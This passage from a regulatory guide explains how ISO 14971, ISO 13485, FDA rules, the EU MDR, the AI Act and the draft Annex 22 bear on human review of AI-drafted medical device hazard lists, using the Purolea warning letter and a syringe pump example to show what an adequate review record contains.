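ISO 14971 and medical device law apply to a risk analysis whether a person or an AI drafts it, but neither contains rules specific to AI drafting. Their binding duties concern competence, approval and records. Regulators have been more explicit about AI in drug manufacturing, where a US enforcement case and a draft European guideline deal with human review. Neither the case nor the guideline binds device manufacturers, so applying them to an AI-drafted hazard list is an inference.

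### What ISO 14971 requires, whoever drafts

ISO 14971 is a voluntary standard, although laws and contracts often make it hard to avoid. It requires everyone who performs a risk management task to be competent, based on education, training, skills and experience that suit the task. Where appropriate, they must also know the device or similar ones, how people use it, the technologies involved or the analysis technique. The manufacturer must keep records of this competence.

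These requirements apply to persons, so an LLM cannot meet them, however good its output. The person who accepts a candidate item is performing the task and needs the competence for that item. In the syringe pump example, the engineer's training and experience would qualify them to judge how much fluid the line stores, but not how a newborn responds to a missed dose. Although the standard does not say so explicitly, the analysis technique arguably now includes the drafting tool, in which case reviewers should also know the tool's typical errors.

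The records of each risk analysis must identify the device, the people and organisation who carried out the analysis, and its scope and date. An AI draft complicates all of these except the device:

- **People.** An LLM is neither a person nor an organisation, so its name cannot fill this entry. Naming an engineer who only clicked "accept" would fill it, but the engineer would not have carried out an analysis.
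- **Scope.** The documents behind the syringe pump draft covered only flow rates of 5 mL per hour and above. A scope of "all flow rates" would have been false until the nurse added the missing hazard.
- **Date.** The tool may generate a row on Monday and the engineer may edit it on Thursday, after the design has changed. The date that matters is when people made their decisions, together with the design version they used.

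The standard lets manufacturers start from an existing risk analysis of a similar device, as far as the differences between the devices allow. An AI draft is a comparable starting point, but there may be no way to tell which devices' analyses it resembles.

The traceability that the standard requires of the file covers only hazards that someone has identified. The old syringe pump file could have passed a full traceability check without the row about newborns.

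ISO 14971 requires the risk management plan to contain requirements for reviewing risk management activities, and the review before release must confirm that the manufacturer has carried out the plan. The standard does not set a number of reviewers, a minimum time per row or the share of errors a reviewer must catch, and it does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who ran the tool. A manufacturer can write its own rules for AI drafts into the plan, where an auditor can check whether it followed them. If the plan calls for two separate reviewers on every row about serious harm and the team used one, the manufacturer has not carried out its plan, so it should promise only a review that it has the staff to do.

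### The US device regulation

The US quality management system regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, makes ISO 13485, but not ISO 14971, binding on device manufacturers. ISO 13485 requires a documented risk management process, with records, and refers to ISO 14971 for further information. A manufacturer could in principle use another method, but FDA recognises ISO 14971 and most manufacturers have little reason to depart from it.

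Several ISO 13485 requirements apply to an AI-drafted analysis as they do to any other. The manufacturer must review documents for adequacy and approve them before issue. The results of risk management are also design inputs (requirements the design has to meet), which the manufacturer must review and approve. An engineer who starts designing from an unreviewed AI hazard list has therefore skipped a required step, even if someone reviews the list before the device goes on sale. Software validation is a separate duty and does not replace these approvals.

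The change in US regulation removed an explicit requirement that every design review include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, but does not expressly require such a person. People readily defer to a draft they helped to produce, so a manufacturer would do well to keep the old practice.

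### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter, a formal notice of significant violations, to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small company in Michigan that made homeopathic drugs. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, it was the first such letter about a company's use of AI as a compliance tool. Earlier letters about AI concerned whether the AI system was itself a medical device.

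FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of a company whose owner told investigators that she had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records in order to comply with FDA requirements. The investigators found that the company had sold its products without process validation, meaning evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

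FDA cited the company under two drug regulations. Failing to review the AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The other regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires process validation. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant and gave it 15 working days to respond.

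AI was only one of the problems. Investigators had seen insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It had already stopped production when FDA wrote, so the letter is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a competent manufacturer whose reviewers missed an error.

Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, interprets the case as automation bias, in which polished output leads reviewers to check less. Ignorance explains the case at least as well, because an owner who had never heard of process validation could have left it out of procedures she wrote herself. The case does match the research on automation bias in that it involved both unchecked documents and an omission. Reviewing each AI-written procedure line by line might have corrected the procedures without revealing that one was missing. To notice the omission, someone had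 to know the regulations independently of the tool.

### What carries over to devices

FDA's drug centre sent the letter to one company, so the letter creates no duty for device manufacturers. The table compares its main points with the closest device requirements.

| Point in the letter | Drug rule | Nearest device rule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must approve AI-written documents | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | ISO 13485 requirements to review and approve documents and design inputs |
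| Who approves them | The quality unit | Competent people to whom the manufacturer gives the authority |
| The company must know what to validate | 21 CFR 211.100 | ISO 13485 requirements to validate certain processes and software |
| Legal consequence | The drug is adulterated under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The device is adulterated under section 501(h) of the same act |

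FDA applied an existing approval duty to documents produced by an AI tool. Device manufacturers have a similar duty, so an FDA device inspector could make the same argument about an unreviewed hazard list without any new rule. "The tool never listed that hazard" also seems no better an excuse for a device manufacturer than Purolea's similar excuse was.

The requirement for approval by the quality unit does not carry over exactly to medical devices, because ISO 13485 does not define a department with the same powers. This is fortunate for risk analysis, since a quality manager may be qualified to check that a procedure complies with the rules but is often the wrong person to judge whether a nurse would notice a blocked line.

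FDA also reminded Purolea that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer. Under ISO 13485, the manufacturer similarly remains responsible for outsourced work. If a consultancy drafts the risk analysis, the manufacturer should ask whether the consultancy used AI and who checked the result. Hubmayr considers drug companies' quality agreements with contractors incomplete if they do not cover AI use and human oversight.

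### How much review is enough

The letter says that people must review AI output but not how thoroughly. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, an attorney who believes that FDA does not object to drafting with AI. In her view, the problem was that nobody reviewed the documents or knew enough to recognise the errors. She recommends closed systems, in which the manufacturer knows what source material the tool uses, and notes that FDA did not discuss the inputs.

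Michael Davis, the acting director of FDA's drug centre, later went slightly further than the letter. He said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it, while the letter had required only an "authorized" person. Health Law Advisor, a blog by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, repeats his remarks from the news service Inside Health Policy. The remarks are second-hand and concern drugs, but the distinction is useful for devices too, because someone with the authority to sign may lack the knowledge to find an error.

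The blog post, also published in National Law Review as *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), discusses whether a company could review less once it has shown that its tool is reliable. A standard that allowed this might encourage innovation. Without one, quality staff have good reason to check everything, because FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they miss. The tool then saves less time. Morgan Lewis is stricter, saying that authorised staff must thoroughly review all AI-generated compliance documents.

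Manufacturers may have reason to adjust their review to the tool's reliability. Suppose a draft contains 20 wrong items and a thorough review catches 70% of them, leaving six. If a better tool produces only four wrong items, a quick review that catches 20% of them leaves about three, so the file is more accurate despite the weaker review. But to know this, the manufacturer would have to measure how many errors the tool makes and how many the reviewers catch. A quick review is also unlikely to find hazards that the draft omits.

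FDA cited Purolea for failing to review its documents, so it had no light review to assess and its letter cannot settle the dispute. For devices, ISO 13485 supports matching the depth of review to the possible harm, because it requires a risk-based approach to controlling processes. Basing the depth on possible harm is also easier to defend than basing it on the tool's reliability, which can change with the next model update.

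According to Health Law Advisor, FDA is more likely to set up a voluntary scheme for assessing AI compliance tools than to make approval compulsory. Under such a scheme, FDA's assessment of a tool would not show how well a particular manufacturer's staff review its output.

### EU device law

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding on anyone who sells devices in the EU. Article 10 requires manufacturers to establish, document, implement and maintain a risk management system. Annex I sets out the steps, which closely resemble those of ISO 14971. The results go into the technical documentation, which is the evidence that the device meets the law. The MDR requires this documentation to be clear, organised, readily searchable and unambiguous, so duplicate rows and conflicting scores in a draft are a legal problem.

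The MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A row that ends with "acceptable, no further action" may therefore conform to ISO 14971 under a manufacturer's own criteria but not comply with EU law. LLM training data probably contains many such rows, including some written for other markets. For an EU device, the reviewer should ask what further reduction the team considered, even when the score falls in the acceptable zone.

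Article 15 requires each manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance, with specified qualifications. This person must ensure that the technical documentation exists and is up to date. They do not have to review each hazard personally, but they need some basis for relying on those who did.

Many devices also need an outside assessment. According to a proposal published by the Council of the EU, the MDR divides devices into four risk classes. Depending on the class, the manufacturer may have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses conformity with the law, before it can affix the CE marking needed for sale.

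### Whether the AI Act covers a drafting tool

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the article calls "automation bias"), interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

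These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an in-house drafting tool for risk analysis is probably not one. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) summarises the main test for medical tools. The tool must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR must require a notified body to assess the device.

A medical device has a medical purpose for patients, such as diagnosis or treatment, and a tool that helps engineers write hazard lists does not. The argument that the tool is a safety component is a little stronger. The current definition, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety, and a drafting tool that omits a fatal hazard could contribute to such a danger. But the definition covers a component of a product or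 of an AI system. The pump does not contain the drafting tool and would work as before if the manufacturer deleted it.

AI systems can also be high-risk because of how people use them. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and evaluating workers' performance, but not drafting a product risk analysis. If the review software used AI to rate individual reviewers, for instance from their speed and acceptance rates, that function could be high-risk even though the drafting function was not. A simple count of the seeded errors each reviewer caught would not normally involve AI.

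All of this is inference from the definitions, not a ruling. A manufacturer should not assume that a tool is exempt from regulation just because a person checks its drafts. Legal 500 describes a similar debate about AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical appointment into notes for a doctor to confirm. Some people thought that tools producing only a first draft might not be medical devices, but opinion now seems to be moving towards treating them as devices. The comparison is limited because a scribe's notes can affect a particular patient's treatment and a hazard list does not.

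A manufacturer can still use Article 14 voluntarily as a checklist for its review software. But the article requires awareness of automation bias without setting any level of performance. Awareness did not reduce the number of events that the students in Skitka's study missed, so a manufacturer could satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still have reviewers who overlook most of the missing items.

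### The AI Act's dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the date it entered into force. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, sets out:

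| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The device industry did not get the exemption it had hoped for from direct application of the Act. However, a new paragraph in Article 2 allows the European Commission to limit certain requirements where device law already provides equal or better protection. According to Osborne Clarke, these include the human oversight requirements in Article 14, and the Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Makers of AI-enabled devices therefore cannot yet know which human oversight rules will apply to them in full.

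Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for these products. Joint guidance from the EU's AI Board and its Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), covers how the AI Act and device law fit together, but it is not an official position of the Commission.

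These changes do not affect an ordinary pump with an AI-drafted hazard list. The MDR's risk management duties already apply to it, and a manufacturer that waits until 2028 to organise its review has misunderstood which law applies.

### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

The EU's draft Annex 22 would regulate AI under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. European inspectors wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft does not apply to devices, but it covers human review in more detail than the MDR or ISO 14971.

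The July 2025 draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* says that companies should not use LLMs or other generative AI in critical GMP applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified and trained staff should be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its intended use, which the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

The draft's exclusion of LLMs follows from a more general rule against models that can give different outputs for the same input. That reason does not apply to a repeatable system such as Suzuki's, but the draft still excludes it because it uses an LLM. However, repeatability alone would be a poor reason to allow it.

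The draft's two clauses on review for other AI models apply when a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision. The company should describe that person's responsibility in the model's intended use, and monitor their training and consistent performance as it would for any manual process. It should also keep records, and may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well it has tested the model.

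*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes the draft as allowing less testing of the model in exchange for more control over the reviewer. Bhandari finds that most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Under the draft, a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well people did the job before. Few device manufacturers are likely to have measured how many hazards their teams used to miss.

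Bhandari also gives an example of consistent review that failed. A drug company used AI to classify deviations, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures, and its quality team approved each classification. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. When the company used it at a packaging site, the deviations there lacked the words the model associated with serious problems, so it rated them all low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked plausible by itself, and the company discovered the error only when it compared several months of results from different sites.

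The same could happen with risk scores. If an AI tool rates every hazard of a home-use pump as minor but uses the full range of scores for a similar hospital pump, a reviewer who sees only the home-use file might not notice. Someone should compare scores across files from time to time. The case also shows a gap in the draft's wording, because reviewers can consistently approve wrong output. Monitoring should measure whether reviewers catch errors, as a seeded test does.

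The final text may not keep the ban on generative AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to its *Summary notes* (2026). It then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to get expert advice on allowing such models with safeguards. The questions in EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development (Annex 22)* included what form of human oversight companies still need once they have technical guardrails, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe under any combination of guardrails and oversight. EMA had planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the publication date. The text was still a draft in early November 2026, so it is not a current requirement, even for drugs.

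If device regulators adopted the draft's approach, manufacturers would have to decide whether drafting a hazard list is a critical application. The list affects patients only indirectly, because people decide on each row and then design the device. But a missing row can leave a fatal hazard without a control, and no later step is certain to reveal the omission. Drafting the causes of a minor delay would be much easier to defend as non-critical than drafting the full hazard list for a neonatal pump.

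### Notified bodies and the UK

Staff from two notified bodies discussed AI-written submissions at a conference in Lisbon in May 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that an audience member asked who would be legally responsible if AI put an error in a manufacturer's documents, the notified body missed it, and the device later caused harm. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who chaired the panel, answered that the human who decided what went into the submission is responsible.

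Tom Patten of GMED, a French notified body, pointed to Article 10 of the MDR, which requires manufacturers to confirm that their documentation is accurate. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, said that companies need checks that can catch AI errors, and that people must base decisions on the actual documents instead of an AI summary. These remarks were not formal positions of the speakers' organisations, but they agree with the text of the MDR. None of the speakers objected to AI drafting itself.

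Notified bodies are also starting to use AI. TÜV SÜD has an internal system that checks whether submissions are complete, compares passages for consistency and recognises references to standards. This should help it find a missing document or an outdated citation, but is less likely to reveal that the risk analysis in a complete and consistent submission omits a hazard. If the manufacturer and the notified body both rely on such tools for a first look, both may miss the same problems, so a manufacturer should not count on the notified body's assessment to catch what its own reviewers missed.

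Team-NB, the main European association of notified bodies, has published 92 pages of guidance on what documentation to submit under the MDR, *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026). The guidance does not add legal duties.

The UK is revising its device law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes draft regulations for Great Britain that would bring its rules closer to the EU system and strengthen the requirements for technical documentation. The government expected to adopt them in December 2026. Manufacturers that sell in Great Britain should check the final text, and any newer guidance from the UK regulator or FDA's device centre on AI-drafted documents, before they finalise their review procedure.

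## Writing the record of the review

An auditor usually sees a risk analysis months after the review, when the only evidence of the reviewers' work is what they recorded. A signature under a 200-row table proves that someone approved it, but not how much time they spent checking the rows. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), as quoted by Suzuki, requires notified bodies to document their assessments so that the conclusions can serve as evidence for "persons that are not themselves involved in the assessment". Manufacturers can apply the same standard to their own reviews by asking whether an engineer from another department could work out from the record what the reviewers checked, what they changed and why.

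### The source-linked safety item

Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a record called the source-linked safety item, which could pass this test. Each record keeps one candidate item together with its evidence, checks and review decision. The researchers present the record's 11 fields as a minimum, not a fixed format, and have not yet tried it on real files. Three fields identify the item by its number, its type (such as hazard or risk control) and the part of the device or its use that it concerns. The other eight let someone follow the reasoning.

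The source evidence field names each document and its version. In the syringe pump example, the alarm test supporting row 31 used the old software, and without a version number nobody would know that the result no longer applied. The generated statement is the tool's wording, and the rationale is the reason it generated for the proposal. Reviewers should leave both unchanged and enter corrections separately, because nobody can count the corrections later if reviewers type over the draft. The rationale may help a reviewer understand a row, but it is not evidence for the row because the tool generated it.

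Assumptions are conditions that must be true for the item to hold, such as staff relying on the pump's alarm as their main signal of a blockage. If complaints later show that staff often silence the alarm, a search of this field will find the rows that need rechecking. Uncertainty flags mark weak support, conflicting sources, possible duplicates and disagreement between models. A note on how the reviewer resolved each flag is a useful addition.

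The record shows whether the reviewer accepted, rejected, edited, merged or split the item. Gangopadhyay and colleagues ask for a short justification of important decisions, especially rejected hazards, accepted risk controls, residual-risk decisions and changed scores. The last field, change history, covers later edits, the documents they affect and whether anyone has approved the item again.

### What to add for an AI draft

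The proposal has no separate fields for how the tool produced the draft or how well the reviewer could judge it. A manufacturer should add fields for the model and access route, the settings, the prompt, the time of generation, the reviewer's qualifications, and whether the reviewer had formed a view before seeing the draft.

The model's name alone does not identify what the manufacturer tested, so the record should also include the route. It needs to include both the settings the manufacturer requested and those the provider accepted. Suzuki requested a temperature of 0, the least random setting, from 14 commercial deployments. Eight rejected it, and four accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. An entry reading "temperature 0" would therefore have been accurate for only two of the 14.

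The recorded prompt should include any passages the tool retrieved, since they were part of the model's input. The time of generation lets an auditor check which version of the design was current. Software can store all of this once for each run and link the rows to it.

The reviewer's qualification can be a link to their training record, with a note of the subjects they are competent to judge. The reviewer needs to answer honestly whether they formed their own view before reading the draft, and "no" is acceptable. An auditor who sees a "no" knows that the draft may have anchored the reviewer, so their agreement with the tool is weaker evidence. A "yes" is more convincing if the software recorded when the reviewer saved their own list or score and when they first opened the draft.

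### Which fields a rule requires

No rule discussed here requires the full set of fields. The table separates the requirements from good practice.

| Part of the record | Status |
|---|---|
| Device, scope, date and people responsible for the analysis | Required by ISO 14971 |
| Links from each hazard to its evaluation, controls and residual risk | Required by ISO 14971 |
| Signature and date on the approved analysis | Required by ISO 13485, as FDA interprets it |
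| Changes to the record | ISO 13485 requires them to remain identifiable |
| Reviewer's competence | ISO 14971 requires records of it; linking them to each row is good practice |
| Source document and version for each claim | Good practice |
| Tool's wording, rationale, assumptions and flags | Good practice |
| Decision and reason for each row | Good practice |
| Model, route, settings, prompt and time of generation | Good practice for each run; the validation records have to identify the software |
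| Whether the reviewer formed a view first | Good practice |

In the US, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) makes the ISO 13485 clause on control of records binding. FDA first proposed that manufacturers obtain a signature from everyone who approved a record, but dropped the proposal after many commenters objected that it went further than the old rule. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains that where ISO 13485 uses "approved", the document needs a signature and a date. A 200-row analysis therefore appears to need only one signature, with the software logging the decision on each row.

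Any of the good-practice fields becomes a duty once the manufacturer writes it into the risk management plan.

### A poor entry and an adequate one

Item 6 in the syringe pump example concerned serious injury from an undetected blockage. A poor record of its review would be "AI output reviewed and approved", followed by the engineer's name and a date. The table compares this with an adequate entry, whose version and run numbers are invented.

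| | Adequate entry | What the poor entry leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's proposal | P1 = 1 in 10,000; P2 = 0.001 | Which values the engineer saw |
| Sources | P1: pump log analysis, version 2. P2: none from the tool; engineer added complaint analysis, version 1 | Whether anyone noticed that P2 had no source |
| Assumption | Confirmed complaints reflect how often an undetected blockage injures a patient | What could make the estimate wrong |
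| Decision | Edited: P2 changed to 0.1 | Whether the engineer changed anything |
| Reason | 6 serious injuries in 60 confirmed complaints. Even if 40 further blockages caused no injury, P2 would be 0.06 and the category still "remote" | Why the engineer chose this value |
| Reviewer | Engineer, competent in pump mechanics and complaint analysis. Saw the tool's P2 first | Whether the engineer was qualified or had been anchored |
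| Generation | Run 14, with stored model, route, settings, prompt, retrieved passages and time | What produced the draft |
| Follow-up | Risk control required; linked to the study of earlier blockage detection | Whether the review affected the design |

The decision and the reason for it are the most important parts of the record. The poor entry would read the same if the engineer had left P2 at 0.001 and the risk had passed as acceptable. With the adequate entry, an auditor can open the complaint analysis, divide 6 by 60 and get the same answer. The auditor can also challenge that answer, for instance by asking whether staff report every injury. The note that the engineer saw the tool's P2 first gives the auditor a reason to check other rows where the engineer kept the tool's score.

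A long entry can still be inadequate. "Carefully reviewed against all relevant documentation and found clinically plausible" is longer than the poor entry but gives the auditor nothing to check. An LLM can produce such sentences for every row in seconds, so reviewers should write their own reasons, even if only in a few words.

### What belongs in the plan, the item record and the report

The plan should settle questions that reviewers might otherwise answer to suit the schedule, including what the tool is for, which documents it may search, who reviews which rows, which rows need two people and which decisions need a written reason. It should also set the pass mark for the seeded test. The item record contains the reviewers' decisions.

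The risk management report needs a summary short enough for a busy director to read. For the syringe pump, it could state that the tool proposed six items and that the reviewers accepted one unchanged, edited two, merged one, split one and rejected one. They also added two rows about newborns. If the report gave only "six AI-generated items reviewed", it would be accurate, but the director would not learn that the reviewers had left just one item unchanged or that the tool had missed a potentially fatal hazard.

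The summary should also include the reviewers' latest catch rate with its interval, any departures from the plan, and serious disagreements such as the one over P2 for newborns. FDA recommends recording quantitative data when ISO 13485 calls for evidence, as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

Rejected items should stay out of the active table, where a designer might mistake them for accepted ones. They can go in a searchable list linked to the table, with each item's original wording, the reason for rejection, the reviewer, the date and what would justify reopening it. In the syringe pump example, the result of the lipid test would be a reason to reopen the rejected claim about thick fluids. For a duplicate, the number of the remaining row is usually enough.

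Keeping these decisions also helps with updates, because the tool that Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan would retrieve earlier reviewer decisions after a software change. The tool's document store must label rejected items clearly, or the tool may cite a rejected claim as established.

### Electronic signatures and audit trails under 21 CFR Part 11

The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), applies to electronic records that other FDA regulations require. These include risk management records, which the device regulation requires through ISO 13485. Part 11 does not cover paper records, even those sent electronically.

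Suzuki interprets Part 11 as applying to the expert's recorded judgment, not to the AI output behind it. This is one author's interpretation, not an FDA ruling. Protecting the AI output in the same way would still be prudent, because the reviewer's reasons may make no sense without it.

Part 11 requires an audit trail, a secure log in which the computer records when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Changes must not hide the earlier entry. An ordinary spreadsheet fails this requirement if typing 0.1 over 0.001 erases the old value. An audit trail records that an engineer changed P2 at 14:05, but not why, so the manufacturer still needs the justification field. The regulation also calls for checks that enforce the order of steps, where appropriate. A manufacturer could use such a check to keep the AI draft locked until each reviewer has saved their own hazard list.

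A signed electronic record must include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. These details help distinguish the engineer who checked P2 from the medical director who accepted the residual risk. Each signature must belong to one person, so a quality department cannot sign through a shared account, and an AI agent cannot sign at all. Unless the system uses biometrics, signing requires at least two components, such as a user name and a password. When someone signs several times in one continuous session, only the first signature needs all the components. Before using electronic signatures, people must certify to FDA that they intend them to be as binding as handwritten ones.

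In guidance issued in 2003, FDA announced that it would not enforce Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying while it re-examined the regulation. The policy does not cover Part 11's signature rules, and manufacturers must still keep the records that other regulations require. They must also still validate the drafting tool under ISO 13485.

### How long to keep the record

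The MDR requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after the last device covered by the declaration of conformity goes on the market, or 15 years for implantable devices. If the manufacturer reviews the syringe pump analysis in 2026 and sells the last pump in 2036, it must keep the documentation until at least 2046. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to keep records for at least the lifetime of the device, as they define it, and for no less than two years after release.

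The AI model will probably be gone long before then, so the manufacturer has to store the draft rather than rely on generating it again. Even with Suzuki's repeatable system, only stored outputs remain once its hardware is unavailable. The files should be readable without the tool supplier's software, in case the supplier closes or the manufacturer switches to another.

People also need to be able to find the record. FDA expects manufacturers to make records available during an inspection, or within one or two working days if the records are kept elsewhere. A manufacturer can rehearse this by choosing one row and timing how long it takes to retrieve the draft, the sources and the decision.

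### The objection that nobody will read it

Most of a full log takes none of the reviewers' time, because software can record the prompt, the settings and the times automatically, though the log can run to thousands of pages that nobody opens. Reviewers do have to write the reasons themselves. If 70 of the 200 rows in the pump analysis need a reason and each takes two minutes, this adds about 2 hours 20 minutes to a 30-hour review. Requiring a reason for every row would take 6 hours 40 minutes and might well make the record worse, since reviewers would start pasting the same sentence.

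Asking for fewer reasons on low-risk rows also fits FDA's approach to software testing. An auditor can start with the summary report, choose a few item records and open the log only when something looks wrong.

More documentation does not make a review better. The evidence on accountability is mixed, so reviewers may not find more errors just because they have to write more.

### The objection that rejected hazards create legal exposure

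A record of a rejected hazard can harm the manufacturer in court. If the pump later injures a patient in a way that a reviewer dismissed, the record proves that the company had considered the risk. Countries differ in how much of the record a claimant can obtain, so the manufacturer should take legal advice before it sets its policy.

Deleting rejected hazards is also risky, because the draft may survive in a backup, an email or the AI provider's logs, and the company would then have no explanation for leaving the hazard out. If it had recorded the reason, it could at least defend the decision based on what it knew at the time. A weak reason would be embarrassing in court, but a colleague who reads it earlier may get the decision reversed before anyone is hurt.

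Manufacturers also can't keep frank comments from FDA by putting them in an internal audit report. The old US regulation exempted internal audit, supplier audit and management review reports from inspection. Manufacturers asked FDA to keep the exemption, and several warned that the reports might otherwise become less complete or useful. FDA refused, partly because other regulators already had access to such reports. A manufacturer may mark records as confidential to help FDA decide whether it can disclose them to the public, but the inspector can still see them.

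It is safer to keep rejected hazards in the record and control how people write about them. Reviewers should give facts and reasons and leave out speculation about blame. The manufacturer should apply one retention schedule to all items, because deleting selected items after a complaint would be much harder to defend than the original decision to reject them.

### Questions for the auditor

The auditor, not the manufacturer, should choose which rows to examine, including at least one rejected item and one that the reviewers added. A single weak answer may have an innocent explanation, such as a small update with no missing items, but several together are harder to explain.

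| Question | Answer that suggests review in name only | What a real review can produce |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers change or reject? | "Nothing, the tool is very accurate" | Decisions with reasons, and test results if there were few changes |
| What had the tool missed? | "Its list was complete" | Added rows, or a record of where people searched |
| Where is the evidence for this score? | The reviewer points to the tool's explanation | The passage in the source document, with its version |
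| Did anyone list hazards before seeing the draft? | "Yes", but the list is dated after the draft or copies its wording | A separate list, saved before the reviewer opened the draft |
| Why did this person review this row? | "They sign all our risk files" | Training or experience in the subject of the row |
| How many known errors do the reviewers catch? | "They are experts, so we have never tested them" | A seeded test with its answer key and interval |
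| Where are the rejected items? | "We delete them" | A searchable list with reasons |
| Has anyone ever refused to approve an analysis? | "That would delay the launch" | An analysis that someone sent back, and what changed |

A manufacturer that promises corrective action also needs evidence of it. In its warning letter to Purolea, FDA called the company's response inadequate because it lacked supporting documents or adequate evidence of corrective action. If a manufacturer claims to have reviewed its old AI drafts again, the auditor should ask to see the decisions from the new review.

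The auditor can also ask a reviewer to explain one row using the sources but not the written justification. Few people will remember a single row after several months, but an engineer who understands the complaint data should be able to work out again why P2 is 0.1 and not 0.001.
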